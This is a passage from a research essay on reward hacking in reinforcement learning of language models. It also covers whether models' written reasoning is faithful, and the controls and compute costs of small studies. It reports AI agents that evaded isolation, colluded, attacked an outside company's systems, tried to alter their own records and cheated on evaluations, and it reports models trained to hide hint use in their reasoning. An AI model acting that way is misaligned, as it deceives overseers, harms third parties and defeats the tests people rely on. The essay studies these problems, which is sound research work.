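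| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

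METR has to find the cheating and then decide how to count it. Small studies such as Countdown-Code avoid much of this problem because they can compute the true reward.

In the second, far more serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind Open-R1, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs.

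About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could pass impossible tasks. They could already produce the right answers another way, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have passed by submitting those answers.

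Small models hacked most when they could seldom earn reward honestly, and many of OpenAI's agents similarly had no honest way to succeed. But the lack of honest reward probably led to hacking in a different way. In the LeetCode runs, GRPO made a rare hack common over many updates. OpenAI's agents were being tested rather than trained, and those with impossible tasks realized they couldn't succeed honestly and looked for a way to cheat. Earlier training may have given them that habit, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how it arose.

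Misunderstanding is also less likely to be the explanation than it was for the small models. A clearer prompt seemed to reduce Qwen3-4B's hacking on LeetCode, but OpenAI's instructions had already prohibited other ways of attacking the program. The agents discussed this restriction at length, and those that joined the attack acknowledged that it was out of scope and unethical.

The small studies also have no equivalent of the agents' cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and they joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. A model that writes a single answer to a LeetCode problem has no peers to help and can't plan over several days.

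In the incident, the agents attacked an outside company and tried to alter their own records, but their stated aims were still to get a passing score and help the group. Testing whether a model would frame a colleague might miss this kind of wider misbehaviour. Measuring how much harm a model will do to pass a test may be more useful, and researchers could also do this with small models.

### Whether the stated reasoning is faithful

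Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives partly from their chains of thought. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning the written steps match the process that produced the answer. A chain can be correct without being faithful, for example if a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a valid derivation.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its choices. The trained model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce unfaithful reasoning in a small model, but not how often that happens by accident, because Singhal and Kumar trained the model to do it.

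Golechha and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in Olmo models even though the prompt told the models that their reasoning must match their answers. They trained the models with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, the model often wrote reasoning about how to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. Without the penalty, the reasoning mentioned the hack more often.

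The group later found the same difference over three random seeds with Olmo 32B. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the unfaithful reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty was partly responsible. It probably contributes because it applies to every token, including those in the reasoning. If the model can produce the hack without reasoning about it first, writing about the hack incurs a penalty and earns no extra reward. A hack that follows honest-looking reasoning is also unusual and incurs its own penalty, so whether the reasoning mentions the hack depends on which penalty is larger.

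When a reader removed the chain of thought from one of the released models, the model still hacked in all 20 samples, so the hack didn't require written reasoning in that setting. A frontier agent that has to discover an unfamiliar loophole over several days probably does need written reasoning, so its chain of thought is more likely to reveal what it is doing. Many of OpenAI's agents discussed cheating openly in their chains of thought. They gave much attention to altering the record of their actions but seemingly little to manipulating their reasoning.

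The task can matter as much as the size of the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests how often removing a step from a model's written reasoning changes its answer. In small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, this happened 8% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 55% of the time on grade-school mathematics. For OpenAI's o4-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, it happened 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Small models may need to write out sums that larger ones can do without working, so their reasoning could look more faithful on the same problem. Even if removing any step changes the answer, the answer may also depend on a hint the model never mentions.

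According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2025 experiments found that reinforcement learning on correct answers improved the faithfulness of models' reasoning only up to a point. When training made models exploit a false clue more often, they didn't become more likely to mention it. There is also little evidence on whether such findings hold across model families. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that earlier tests of faithfulness had mostly covered closed models or a single open family, usually DeepSeek's.

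Comparisons with frontier models are harder still because developers don't publish all their training settings. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some training, and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

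A small model's chain of thought can reasonably stand in for a large model's only on narrow questions, such as whether a given training pressure can disconnect the reasoning from the answer. It is a poor guide to how often a frontier model's reasoning is unfaithful, since the frontier model's rate could be higher or lower.

### The case for and against small models

The best argument for small models is that researchers can change one thing and train again. Golechha's group compared three strengths of the drift penalty on four models and trained controls with the loopholes closed. They also released checkpoints, which let an outsider test the effect of removing the chain of thought. Nobody can run such experiments on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't even query it, and they used about $400,000 worth of API credits in six days to analyse what the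 agents had done. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, although some of the attacking agents had been copies of that model.

Small studies also make it easier to discover that an explanation is wrong. Golechha's group tested the models before reinforcement learning and found that the documents had already changed some of them. Someone who tested only the finished models would probably have attributed the whole effect to reward hacking.

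But small open models may lack the associations that make misbehaviour spread. A model that doesn't connect cheating with being bad is less likely to generalize from one to the other. The tasks are also short, and the same hack often works on every problem, so a model can memorize it without learning to look for weaknesses. These models have also had little of the training that shapes a commercial assistant. Golechha and colleagues left out the stages that would have taught the Olmo models to reason at length or given them a consistent character.

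Even a threshold measured in small models may not hold for large ones. Khalifa and colleagues found that the share of cheating examples matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their own models needed a higher concentration because they were much smaller. If so, a developer who relied on a percentage that was safe for small models could let through enough examples to affect a large one.

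These objections are strongest against claims about rates and about which remedies work best. They matter less when a small study identifies a cause that others can test elsewhere. The drift penalty's effect on stated reasoning is a good candidate for such a test, because a developer with a large model could change that one setting and compare the results.

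## Controls and costs for a low-budget study

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family, though some of these also train other models. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey covers work on faulty verifiers, so Qwen may be less common in other research on RLVR. Even so, one flaw in Qwen could distort most of this literature.

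### Why researchers choose Qwen

Qwen became the default choice for fine-tuning quite recently. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked its share of new fine-tuned models using Hugging Face tags that record which model each was built from. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. They trace the rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5 was therefore the obvious recent family to try when the first reproductions began.

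Qwen also came in sizes that a small group could afford to train. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers, including Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. Automated systems inflate such counts, especially for small models. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) lists strong benchmark scores and a permissive licence among the family's other attractions. Because TinyZero, SimpleRL and many later projects published code that starts from Qwen, a new group can begin with settings that already work.

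Some researchers also choose Qwen models for scientific reasons. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge code, used Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because each could be compared cleanly with the matching Qwen2.5 model. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) needed a model that could learn its task but still fail on variations of it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was too weak and Qwen3-4B-Instruct too strong, so the study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

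Choosing a model because it shows an effect is a bad way to find out how common the effect is. When dozens of groups choose the same model for its visible gains, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 40 studies each measure a gain with a random error of 5 points, and contaminated test questions add 10 points to every result. Averaging the studies reduces the random error to about 0.8 points, so the average looks precise, but it is still about 10 points too high.

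### Controls for a claim about ability

In a random-reward arm, a coin flip decides every reward, while the questions, clipping range and number of updates stay the same. This helps avoid wrongly attributing a higher score to the reward's information about which answers were correct. The inverted rewards that Wu and colleagues tried are a poor substitute because they still carry that information. The useful result is the difference in scores between the correct-reward and random-reward arms. Flat scores in the random-reward arm don't prove that the test questions are uncontaminated.

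A format-only control run rewards any answer the checker can read, right or wrong. Comparing results against this run keeps a group from reporting better mathematics when the model has mainly learned where to put its answer. Rewarding answers by coin flip can't isolate the effect of learning the format because it doesn't favour readable answers.

Tests outside the training subject need the same care. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reviewed 18 releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results of this kind in 13 of them. In 13 of the 17 sets, the models wrote out their answers, so a change of format could have raised the score. The releases don't state the method for three others. Only one set came from comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which doesn't require extracting an answer. A group can make this comparison on saved models without more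 training, though it doesn't test how well a model reasons before it answers.

Training a second model family guards against mistaking a property of Qwen for a property of the method. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama, after further pretraining on mathematics, responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. The second model should therefore differ from Qwen in how its developer trained it before the study, not only in name. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example, don't count as a second family.

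The two models also need to be at a similar stage of training and have similar starting scores. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded models for matching their own majority answer. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but the Llama model was also more than five times as large. Even a well-run comparison can be ambiguous if the second model is too weak to learn the task.

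If the second model is an OLMo, the group can also search its pretraining data for the test questions, to avoid mistaking recalled answers for solutions to unseen problems. A developer's list of sources is no replacement for this search. Chen and colleagues believed that their training questions were new to Qwen2.5-Math because none of the datasets appeared among its listed sources, but the same questions could have been on ordinary web pages. Even a search may miss a reworded question.

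Test questions newer than the model also protect against contamination when the pretraining data is secret, but they don't stay new for long. AIME 2025 took place before Qwen3 was released, so its questions could have been in Qwen3's training data. Freshly generated problems avoid this, and a study can use far more of them than the 30 in AIME 2025.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a group can check a popular benchmark for contamination with a partial-prompt test, which gives the model the opening words of test questions to see whether it can finish them. Success suggests that the model has already seen the questions, but failure doesn't show that the benchmark is clean.

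The best-prompt baseline keeps a group from crediting training with points that a better prompt would have added. The group tries several prompts on the untrained model, picks the best one using questions outside the test set, and reports the model's test score with that prompt as the starting point. The trained model should get the same choice of prompts, or the comparison will favor the untrained model.

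Several seeds are necessary because a single run can succeed by chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. A group that picked three of those runs at random would have had a 1 in 12 chance of seeing no collapses and the same chance of seeing three.

Three seeds also give a rather blunt comparison of average scores. If the scores in each arm vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two arms has a standard error of

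$$s\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}\approx 0.82\,s$$

With so few runs, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or $2.3\,s$, to pass the usual 5% test. If $s$ is 5 points, the threshold is more than 11 points, while the gap between correct and random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* was less than 8 points.

### Controls for a claim about reward hacking

A training run with random rewards tests whether a score gain depends on the reward. A twin environment tests whether hacking depends on the loophole by keeping the same problems, prompts and starting model but removing the flaw from the checker. In the LeetCode setup, loading the real tests after the model's answer instead of before it would close the loophole without changing the prompt.

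The twin keeps a group from blaming the loophole for effects that ordinary training also causes. Models may write test functions out of habit, and their answers to questions about alignment may drift during any long run. The twin also shows how well the model would have learned the task without hacking, so a group can tell whether a remedy for hacking has made the model less capable.

Logging the true reward beside the proxy helps researchers avoid mistaking a rising proxy reward for progress. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model's majority answer served as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the proxy reward kept rising. The true reward must stay out of the updates, because using it there would correct the flawed reward that the experiment is meant to study. Logging the true reward costs little on tasks where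 a program can compute it, which is a good reason to choose such a task.

Seeds matter here too, but a clear outcome needs fewer of them. Suppose all three runs with the loophole end in hacking and none of their three twins do. If the loophole made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three hacking runs fell in the loophole arm. The same split in a second family would lower the chance to 1 in 400. For a claim like this, a second family is therefore more useful than a few extra seeds in the first.

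The table shows how I would rank the controls for each kind of claim, and which of them require more training:

| Control | Extra training | Claim about ability | Claim about reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-reward arm | yes | essential | little use |
| Format-only arm | yes | essential | little use |
| Second model family | yes | essential for a general claim | essential for a general claim |
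| Open pretraining data | none if the second model is an OLMo | useful | useful for checking whether the model has read about the hack |
| New test questions | no | essential | useful |
| Partial-prompt test | no | useful | little use |
| Best-prompt baseline | no | essential | useful in another form |
| Several seeds | yes | essential | essential |
| True reward beside the proxy | no | useful | essential |
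| Twin environment | yes | not needed | essential |

The other form of the prompt control is a run with clearer instructions, which tests whether the model misunderstood the task. Unlike the baseline for ability, this control requires more training. A study of ability should still log the true reward if its verifier makes mistakes, as most verifiers do.

### How the survey's protocol compares

Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol that includes most of these controls. Under it, a study reports random-reward and format-reward baselines, results on more than one model family and on tests newer than the model, a contamination check, some measure of variation between seeds, and the true reward alongside the training reward.

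The protocol doesn't require a best-prompt baseline, a model with open pretraining data or a twin environment. The missing baseline is the most serious omission, because a better prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 20 points. A study could follow the whole protocol and still report most of that improvement as a gain from training, although the format-reward arm would probably reveal the problem. The protocol is meant for studies of verifier errors, which may be why it covers prompts less thoroughly.

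The protocol is stricter about verifiers than the list above. A study should report the verifier's version and settings, since four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms. The protocol also calls for false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a checker that works well on the first batch may do much worse once the model has changed how it writes.

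Several of the other requests cost almost nothing because the group already has the data. They include pass@k as well as pass@1, scores for both the final and the best checkpoint, and results for individual problems, since averages can hide large losses. In one set of experiments without answer keys, the models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. The protocol also calls for releasing each verdict, which would let a critic re-score the answers without training a model.

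### What 24 runs would cost

A study with four arms, three seeds and two model families needs 24 runs. For a claim about ability, the arms could be a correct reward, a random reward, a format-only reward and the new reward under study. For a claim about a remedy for reward hacking, they could be a task with a loophole and a matching task without it, each trained with and without the remedy. Comparing the two arms without the loophole shows how much the remedy harms performance when there is no hacking to prevent.

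Wong and colleagues paid about $60 for each of their more expensive runs in late 2025, so 24 such runs would cost about $1,440. Each took about 3.5 hours on five H200 GPUs, or 17.5 GPU-hours, at roughly $3.43 per GPU-hour. The fifth GPU stored the internal activations that some monitors need. Runs without it took about 12 GPU-hours, which would cost around $41 each at the same rate.

H200 prices have risen sharply since then. Cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand rate from $4.50 to $5.40 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. By 28 November the average market price was higher still, at $6.88, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which put the older H100 at $2.95. The table applies these prices to the same GPU-hours:

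| Chip and price per GPU-hour | One 17.5-hour run | 24 such runs | 24 runs of 12 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, late 2025, $3.43 | $60 | $1,440 | $990 |
| H200, Nebius, October 2026, $5.40 | $95 | $2,270 | $1,560 |
| H200, late November 2026, $6.88 | $120 | $2,890 | $1,980 |
| H100, late November 2026, $2.95 | $52 | $1,240 | $850 |

The H100 row assumes that a run takes no longer than on an H200, which is optimistic because the H100 has less memory and reads it more slowly. Even so, a run would have to take 2.3 times as long on an H100 to cost as much as on an H200, so the H100 is probably cheaper for models of this size. Quotes for the H100 also vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October it cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in a typical advertisement.

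The 24 runs are only part of the cost. On the project's funding page, Wong lists $7,025 for GPU rental, enough for 117 of the $60 runs, and $884 for a language model to judge answers. The project compared many more conditions than this plan does, but some of the money presumably went on trial runs and failed settings. A group with only $1,440 and no working setup should plan for fewer conditions.

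### What the budget can't buy

The $60 paid for 200 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter model, with its long-reasoning mode switched off and each answer limited to 1,536 tokens. The run trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Longer answers quickly raise the cost of a run because generating them takes most of the computing. In a typical main run for *Olmo 3*, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125. Its runs from the base model allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. If answers became ten times as long, a $60 run would cost something like $600, and the 24 runs would cost over $14,000 even at the 2025 price.

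Training a reasoning model properly costs even more. After Ai2 made its software much faster, one pass through the training questions still took five eight-GPU machines seven days. That is 6,720 GPU-hours, or nearly $20,000 at November's H100 price. DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, enough for about 140 of the $1,440 studies. Outsiders can't run zero RL on Alibaba's two largest Qwen3 models at any budget, because Alibaba didn't release their base models.

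Three seeds are also too few to show that something doesn't happen. If a model hacks in 63% of runs, there is still a 5% chance that three runs in a row will be clean. At the same 5% threshold, eight clean runs would rule out hacking rates above about 31%, and ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 clean runs, more than twice as many runs as the whole study contains.
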